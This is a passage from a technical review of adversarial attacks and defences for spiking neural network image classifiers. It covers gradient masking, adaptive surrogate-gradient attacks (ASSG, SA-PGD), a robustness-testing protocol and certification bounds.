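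The same fault appears in Xu and colleagues' tests of surrogates. White-box APGD with the fast sigmoid fooled the directly trained VGG-16 17.4% of the time, while adversarial images crafted on a convolutional ResNet-20 fooled it 67.2% of the time. This gap is too large to be explained by the different image samples used in the two tests.

This comparison can also reveal reporting errors. In Xu and colleagues' transfer results, images crafted on the five-step converted VGG-16 apparently fooled that network 60.1% of the time and its ten-step version 96.8% of the time. Images crafted on the ten-step version also apparently fooled the other network more often than their own. The two columns are most likely swapped, since white-box APGD succeeded 94.1% of the time on a converted VGG-16 elsewhere in the paper.

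A white-box attack can outperform black-box attacks and still be weak. On Hao and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 VGG-11, white-box PGD with BPTR succeeded 61.5% of the time, more than any black-box attack they tried on that network. HART reached 83.5%, so at least a fifth of the images were vulnerable but BPTR failed on them.

*MPD-SGR* relies on the check to support its defence. Its black-box attacks were weaker than its white-box ones, from which it concludes that the robustness does not come from a faulty gradient. The result is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't establish it. The stand-in was also trained without the defence, so it may have been a poor match for the defended target.

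White-box and black-box success rates will both be low if the evaluator uses the same poor surrogate for both attacks and a similar spiking network as the black-box stand-in. A conventional stand-in avoids this problem because its gradients are exact, and Square Attack avoids it because it uses no gradient. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) instead uses black-box FGSM tests to compare gradients computed across all time steps with those from a hybrid method.

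### Low transfer and safety

A low transfer rate can reveal little about a network's robustness. Images crafted on the other 11 models fooled SEW ResNet at most 15.3% of the time, but a white-box attack with the same budget fooled it 92.0% of the time. Adversarial examples existed within that budget for most images, but attacks on the other models rarely found them.

Low transfer makes an attack harder for someone who has only stand-in models and cannot query the target. But the attacker can try several stand-ins and may need to succeed only once. If each image had an independent 15% chance of fooling the network, at least one of 20 would succeed about 96% of the time.

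## Testing networks that are said to be robust

When a paper calls a spiking network robust, the evidence is usually a failed attack. Some papers attribute the robustness to the spiking neurons themselves, and others to a defence. In both cases, the attack may have failed only because its gradient was poor.

### Claims of natural robustness

In an early study of this question, *Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters*, El-Allami, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) trained a small spiking network on MNIST with many combinations of firing threshold θ and number of time steps T. They then used white-box PGD to attack the networks that reached at least 70% accuracy.

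Robustness varied widely with θ and T. With θ = 0.25 and T = 56, accuracy fell from 95% to 8% at a budget of 1. With θ = 0.75 and T = 72, it started at 97% and fell by only about 6%. The best setting beat a conventional network of the same design by up to 85%, but another setting did worse than that network.

These budgets are suspiciously large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the budget limits the change to each pixel, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can do better than guessing on such images, so 91% accuracy at a budget of 1 shows that the attack failed. The result is less extreme if the researchers rescaled the pixels before attacking. But changing θ or T also changes how far the potentials lie from the threshold, and therefore how much gradient the surrogate passes.

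Luu and Luu (2026), in *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness*, found that undefended SEW ResNets could be more accurate under attack than networks trained with published defences. Under seven-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, their SEW ResNet-50 kept 40.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 22.7% for a network trained with SNN-RAT. However, the SEW ResNet-50's clean accuracy was only 73.3%, compared with 92.7% for the SNN-RAT network.

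They attribute this robustness to sparse gradients, in which many entries are zero. Much of the sparsity came from max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch and passes gradient only to that value. When they trained SEW ResNet-18 with average pooling instead, accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 25.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.8%.

To check for gradient masking, Luu and Luu measured the size of the gradient throughout the network and found it stable. This rules out a gradient that vanishes completely, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack. They acknowledge that masking may have influenced their results. They also call for stronger attacks on networks whose gradients are too sparse for ordinary white-box attacks to work, a condition that fits the definition of gradient masking.

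The pooling experiment is inconclusive because average pooling could make the network more fragile or only give the attacker a better gradient. A better test would keep the max-pooling network and use the gradient of average pooling only in the backward pass. If the attack improved, gradient masking would explain at least part of the robustness.

The encoding could also give the attack misleading gradients. These networks use phase coding, which sends a pixel's brightness as binary digits, one per time step. Raising a pixel from 127/255 to 128/255 changes all eight digits, so the attacker needs a good approximation of the encoder's derivative.

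Papers continue to claim that spiking networks are robust. *Burst Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) tests what it calls intrinsic robustness with FGSM and PGD. It reports the best results on CIFAR-10 against single-step attacks, which are a weak test.

### How current defences work

Most defences build on adversarial training (AT), in which the network learns from attacked inputs. Regularised adversarial training (RAT), the method in SNN-RAT, adds a penalty on the weights that limits each layer's Lipschitz constant, the most the layer can magnify a change in its input. Sparsity regularisation (SR) instead penalises dense input gradients, so that fewer pixels affect the loss.

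Two newer defences move membrane potentials away from the threshold. *MPD-SGR* penalises the share of potentials inside the surrogate's window. It assumes that the distance U − θ is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the window extends a distance γ on each side of the threshold, the share inside it is

Ω = Φ((μ + γ)/σ) − Φ((μ − γ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, with γ = 1, moving μ from −0.5 to −1.5 and raising σ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the share from 84% to 30%. The training loss includes the average of Ω over layers, channels and time steps.

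*Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes threshold guarding optimisation (TGO), which penalises membrane potentials that are close to the firing threshold. The penalty for each potential U is max(0, δ − |U − θ|), where θ is the threshold and δ is the desired distance from it. TGO also adds random noise to the potentials, so that a small disturbance changes a neuron's chance of firing only slightly. It reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by about 40%.

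Moving membrane potentials away from the threshold can make a network more robust, but it also reduces the surrogate gradient. If an attack that uses only the training surrogate fails, either or both of these effects could be the reason.

### What the defences report

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The first six rows come from the TGO paper, which used WRN-16, a wide residual network, with four time steps. The last four come from *MPD-SGR*, which used VGG-11 with eight time steps. Both papers trained their AT networks on two-step PGD with a budget of only 2/255.

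| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-16, no defence | 93.3% | 14.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WRN-16, TGO | 88.8% | 51.4% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| WRN-16, AT | 91.3% | 39.1% | 21.2% | 12.9% |
| WRN-16, AT + TGO | 88.2% | 63.0% | 42.5% | 20.1% |
| WRN-16, RAT | 91.4% | 42.0% | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| WRN-16, RAT + TGO | 87.3% | 69.2% | 54.6% | 33.1% |
| VGG-11, SR | 91.0% | 31.7% | 8.6% | – |
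| VGG-11, MPD-SGR | 91.6% | 47.6% | 20.6% | – |
| VGG-11, AT + SR | 88.3% | 44.3% | 28.6% | – |
| VGG-11, AT + MPD-SGR | 90.7% | 59.3% | 33.4% | – |

Increasing the number of attack steps from 7 to 40 lowered the accuracy of the network with RAT and TGO by more than 21 points, and the network with TGO but no adversarial training lost nearly all its accuracy. The seven-step results for MPD-SGR may therefore also be too favourable.

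TGO's component tests suggest that its penalty, which keeps membrane potentials away from the threshold, partly weakens the attack. On a CIFAR-100 VGG-11 trained with RAT, adding only the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2% but lowered accuracy under 40-step PGD from 6.9% to 6.2%. Adding only TGO's noise raised accuracy under 40-step PGD to 9.1%.

An attack on a network with random neurons should average the gradient over several random draws. The TGO paper tried this on CIFAR-100, using APGD with three draws per step. AT with TGO kept 4.5 percentage points more accuracy than AT with SR when the attack ran for seven steps, but only 0.3 points more (7.5% against 7.2%) when it ran for 40.

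*MPD-SGR* and *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which proposes another defence, also check for five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack beats a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- A larger budget does not make the attack stronger.
- An attack with no budget limit does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient misses.

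Both defences pass all five checks, and accuracy in the second paper falls to 0% in several settings as the budget grows. The checks can reveal a badly broken gradient, but an attack can pass them all and still miss many adversarial examples.

### A surrogate that adapts during the attack

Wang and colleagues designed a stronger attack for testing defended networks. They start from their measure of gradient vanishing for a neuron at distance d from its threshold:

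G(d) = ∫ g(u) du, with u running from −d to d

A sharper surrogate is more accurate but raises G, so the aim is to make it as sharp as possible while keeping the average of G below a chosen limit q. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write the surrogate as g(u) = a·k(a·u), where k is a fixed shape with area 1 and a is the sharpness. The measure at distance d is then H(a·d), where H(z) is the area under k between −z and z.
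2. Surrogates never rise as the distance from the threshold grows. Each extra unit of distance therefore adds no more area than the last, and H is concave.
3. For a concave function, the average of the outputs is at most the output of the average (Jensen's inequality). If d̄ is the neuron's average distance during the attack, the average of G is at most H(a·d̄).
4. Choose a so that H(a·d̄) = q. This gives a = ω/d̄, where ω is the value at which H equals q.

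For a rectangular surrogate, ω = q and the window's total width is 2d̄/q. Neuron A in the two-neuron example was 0.2 above its threshold at step 2. With q = 0.87, its window would be 0.46 wide, just enough to include that potential, which lay outside the fixed rectangle of width 0.3.

The attacker can't know the average distance in advance, because the potentials change as the attack alters the input. The adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG) therefore keeps a running average for each neuron, time step and input. If dₖ is the distance at attack step k, the updates are

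Mₖ = 0.9·Mₖ₋₁ + 0.1·dₖ

Dₖ = 0.9·Dₖ₋₁ + 0.1·|dₖ − Mₖ|

a = ω / (Mₖ + 1.5·Dₖ)

M tracks the average distance, and D tracks how much the distance varies. D widens the surrogate for a neuron whose potential varies a lot.

M starts at 1, so the surrogate takes time to adapt. For a neuron that stays 0.2 from its threshold, M is still 0.48 after 10 steps and reaches about 0.20 after 50. This may explain why, in Wang and colleagues' tests, STBP and HART raised the loss faster than ASSG at first, but ASSG later overtook them. A ten-step test would miss most of ASSG's advantage.

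### SA-PGD

Ordinary PGD moves every pixel by the full step size, however unreliable its gradient is. Stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD), also by Wang and colleagues, uses the gradient's history to set each pixel's step. With ∇ for the current input gradient, it computes

mₖ = 0.5·mₖ₋₁ + ∇/‖∇‖₁

vₖ = 0.8·vₖ₋₁ + ∇²/‖∇²‖₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + clip(ηₖ·mₖ/(√vₖ + ξ), −ηₖ, ηₖ))

The calculation is separate for each pixel, except that ‖·‖₁ sums absolute values over all pixels. The constant ξ prevents division by zero, and the step size ηₖ shrinks according to APGD's rules. The clip limits each pixel's change to ηₖ per step, and the projection Π keeps the total change within the budget.

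Suppose two pixels always have gradients of the same size, but the first pixel's gradient keeps its sign while the second's alternates. In the long run, m is three times as large for the first pixel, while v is the same for both. Before clipping, the first pixel therefore moves three times as far per step, and the second pixel's moves mostly cancel out.

The clip also matters. Without it, a similar attack did better than APGD over a few steps but fell behind over many.

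### Defended networks under the new attack

Wang and colleagues trained networks with four defences, using five-step PGD with the full test budget of 8/255. The fourth, TRADES, is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The next table gives attack success rates after 100 steps. All columns use APGD except the last, which combines ASSG with SA-PGD.

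| Data and training | Clean accuracy | STBP | BPTR | RGA | HART | PDSG | ASSG | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AT | 78.7% | 75.4% | 66.5% | 63.9% | 77.2% | 69.3% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, RAT | 80.0% | 70.8% | 61.8% | 61.1% | 73.2% | 67.4% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, AT + SR | 77.9% | 60.8% | 54.5% | 52.6% | 65.8% | 56.2% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 59.8% | 57.0% | 70.6% | 59.2% | 75.9% | 79.6% |
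| CIFAR-100, AT | 51.9% | 88.2% | 82.8% | 82.5% | 89.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, RAT | 55.4% | 83.3% | 76.7% | 77.3% | 84.8% | 79.7% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AT + SR | 52.1% | 82.8% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 85.1% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.1% | 84.3% | 78.9% | 79.0% | 86.1% | 79.2% | 87.6% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, AT | 79.7% | 36.1% | 33.0% | 32.1% | 35.4% | 33.4% | 47.0% | 49.1% |
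| CIFAR10-DVS, RAT | 82.5% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 30.2% | 34.0% | 33.2% | 42.5% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, AT + SR | 79.4% | 36.3% | 31.9% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 43.6% |
| CIFAR10-DVS, TRADES | 76.6% | 34.2% | 32.2% | 30.7% | 34.0% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 36.8% |

ASSG had the highest success rate in every row, leading by 1 to 11 points with APGD. SA-PGD raised ASSG's success rate further but made little difference with BPTR, RGA, PDSG or STBP, so a better search algorithm does not make up for a poor gradient.

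RGA and PDSG did worse than STBP here, although the papers that introduced them reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier comparisons, which used ten-step PGD, favored methods that raise the loss quickly at the start.

On the CIFAR-10 AT network, SA-PGD succeeded 75.1% of the time with the surrogate used in training, 84.0% with an arctangent surrogate at the best fixed sharpness, and 88.4% with ASSG, which adapts the sharpness. An evaluator can therefore get about two thirds of ASSG's improvement by trying several fixed sharpness values with an ordinary surrogate.

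The gap was much larger for the parallel spiking neuron (PSN), which has no reset and learns a separate threshold for each time step. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of these neurons, SA-PGD succeeded 43.4% of the time with HART, 78.6% with STBP and 98.6% with ASSG. Wang and colleagues call this false robustness. Depth may also matter, since ASSG beat STBP by almost 20 points on their deepest CIFAR-10 network, which has 43 layers.

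ASSG did slightly worse than HART on networks with Poisson encoding. On CIFAR-10, SA-PGD, averaging ten random draws per step, succeeded 62.8% of the time with ASSG and 63.6% with HART. But ASSG may not have had time to adapt. It used a slower running average, with a coefficient of 0.99 instead of 0.9, and ran for only 50 steps, so the arbitrary starting value still had about 61% of the weight in M at the end.

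Even the highest success rates in the table are lower bounds. They kept rising slightly after 1,000 steps, and giving D more weight raised the result on the CIFAR-10 AT network from 88.4% to 89.3%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. The evidence is strongest for CIFAR-10. If the success rates count only images that the network first classified correctly, the AT network keeps 19% accuracy under APGD with the training surrogate and 9% under ASSG with SA-PGD. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies are 6% and 4%, so the APGD estimate was already low and left less room for overestimation.

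Adversarial training usually uses 5 to 10 steps of PGD with the training surrogate, so the network learns to resist a weak attack. A stronger attack during training might produce a more robust network, but running 100 steps per batch would take a great deal of computation.

### What the defences still achieve

The table above has no undefended networks, so it can't show that defences are useless. Other tests suggest that adversarial training helps. *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences on CIFAR-10, using eight time steps, 50-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. It tests each defence with direct encoding and with its own method, stochastic quantisation encoding (SQE). The table below gives accuracy under attack.

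| Training | VGG-11, direct | VGG-11, SQE | WRN-16, direct | WRN-16, SQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.1% |
| AT | 14.1% | 20.8% | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| RAT | 13.2% | 24.1% | 13.1% | 26.6% |
| SR | 8.1% | 22.0% | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| TGO | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 21.3% |

With direct encoding, AT and RAT kept 13% to 15% accuracy, while the undefended networks fell to 0%. TGO on its own gave no protection, and the TGO paper similarly reports only 0.5% accuracy under 40-step PGD. The paper's best results come from combining TGO with adversarial training, but this test did not include that combination.

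SR also seems to work best with adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, AT with SR kept about 18% accuracy under the strongest attack, roughly double the 9% for AT alone. TRADES kept about 17% and RAT about 11%. These figures again count only images that the network first classified correctly. Some of the gain from SR may come from a weaker gradient, since ASSG's lead over the training surrogate was larger with SR than without it.

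SQE protects the network by adding randomness to the input. It divides the brightness range into N equal intervals and, at every time step, randomly rounds each pixel up or down to the edge of its interval, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original brightness. With N = 4, for example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.75 with probability 0.4 and 0.5 with probability 0.6. Setting N = 1 gives Poisson encoding, and a very large N approaches direct encoding.

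SQE raised accuracy under attack in every row but lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 7 points. Ten-step APGD was weaker than ten-step PGD on every network that used SQE. On the WRN-16 with RAT, accuracy with SQE was 48.4% under APGD and 33.7% under PGD, whereas with direct encoding APGD was slightly stronger than PGD. APGD compares losses to determine when to reduce its step size, and random encoding makes those comparisons unreliable. A better-adapted attack might therefore lower the accuracies for SQE.

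It is unclear whether anyone has yet tested a 2026 defence with ASSG. The main tests of TGO use FGSM, PGD, APGD and a version of PGD that tries several target labels. In *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck*, Zha, Fan and colleagues (2026) propose a defence that limits how much the hidden spikes reveal about the input beyond its label. They test it with FGSM and two multi-step versions, and limit their claim to the attacks they evaluated. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so others can run the missing tests.

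Even the best spiking results are well below those of conventional networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a conventional ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. That test used AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of attacks, and the other attacks in the set succeeded on no images where APGD had failed. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but it does not support the idea that spiking networks are inherently more robust.

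### A test protocol

These results suggest a minimum test for any new claim of robustness to small image changes:

1. Attack with several surrogates, try different widths for each, and include ASSG. Count an image as vulnerable if any run fools the network.
2. Use at least 100 steps, and continue until the success rate levels off.
3. If the encoder or the neurons are random, average the gradient over enough draws that the result stops changing, and test the altered images on fresh draws.
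4. Run Square Attack and a transfer attack from a conventional network. If either fools images that the white-box attack missed, improve the white-box attack.
5. Raise the budget until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. If it stays higher when the attacker can turn every image grey, the attack is faulty.
6. Report clean accuracy and the share of all test images that survive every attack.

ASSG's time and memory requirements are manageable. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 100 steps on a batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images took 15.4 seconds and 13.6 gigabytes, roughly 40% more of each than STBP. At that speed, one run over all 10,000 test images takes about ten minutes.

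### What a certificate adds

A network can pass this protocol and still fail against an untried attack. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a given budget can change the predicted label. Attacks give an upper limit on a network's accuracy against the best possible attacker, and certificates give a lower limit.

For very small budgets, an evaluator can test every possible change, as Seong and colleagues did when they moved single spikes by one step. Larger budgets need a mathematical bound.

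One approach bounds the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network. If the output scores move by at most L per unit of input change, both measured by Euclidean length, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most √2·L per unit. When the correct class leads every other class by at least m, no input change smaller than m/(√2·L) can alter the prediction.

Nicholson (2026), in *Sharpness Aware Surrogate Training for Spiking Neural Networks*, derives such a bound for a network that replaces spikes with a smooth function in the forward pass too:

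L = W·(B·A·S)ⁿ / √T

Here n is the number of layers, B is the maximum slope of the smooth function, and A and W are upper bounds on how much the hidden layers and the readout, respectively, can magnify their inputs. S is the sum 1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹, where r is the leak factor plus θ·B, and r must be below 1.

For example, with modest values of five layers, four time steps, a leak factor of 0.5, θ = 1, B = 0.4 and A = W = 1, L is about 2.5. A lead of 1 is then safe from input changes of length up to 0.29, measured over all time steps together. For a directly encoded colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this allows a change of about 0.7/255 to every value, less than a tenth of the usual budget.

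The bound also doesn't apply to the real spiking network. A real spike function jumps from 0 to 1, so an arbitrarily small change can alter the output, and no finite Lipschitz constant exists. The smooth and spiking networks can behave very differently. On N-MNIST, accuracy after standard training was only 65.7% when real spikes replaced the smooth function. Nicholson's training method raised this to 94.7%, but the proof still covers only the smooth version.

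Random encoding makes it possible to certify the real network, and Dikmen cites work on certifying rate-encoded networks. A simple bound shows the idea. Suppose the absolute changes an attacker makes to the pixels add up to s. If the clean and attacked images are encoded with the same random draws, each pixel's spike differs at a given time step with probability equal to the absolute change in that pixel. Over T time steps, the two encoded inputs are therefore identical with probability at least 1 − T·s, so the probability of the correct label can fall by at most T·s.

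If the network gives the correct label on 90% of draws and T = 4, a majority vote over many draws is safe as long as s, the total change across the image, is below 0.1 (about 25/255). The evaluator has to estimate the 90% from a sample and allow for sampling error. Changing every value of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 makes s about 96, nearly a thousand times the limit of the guarantee.
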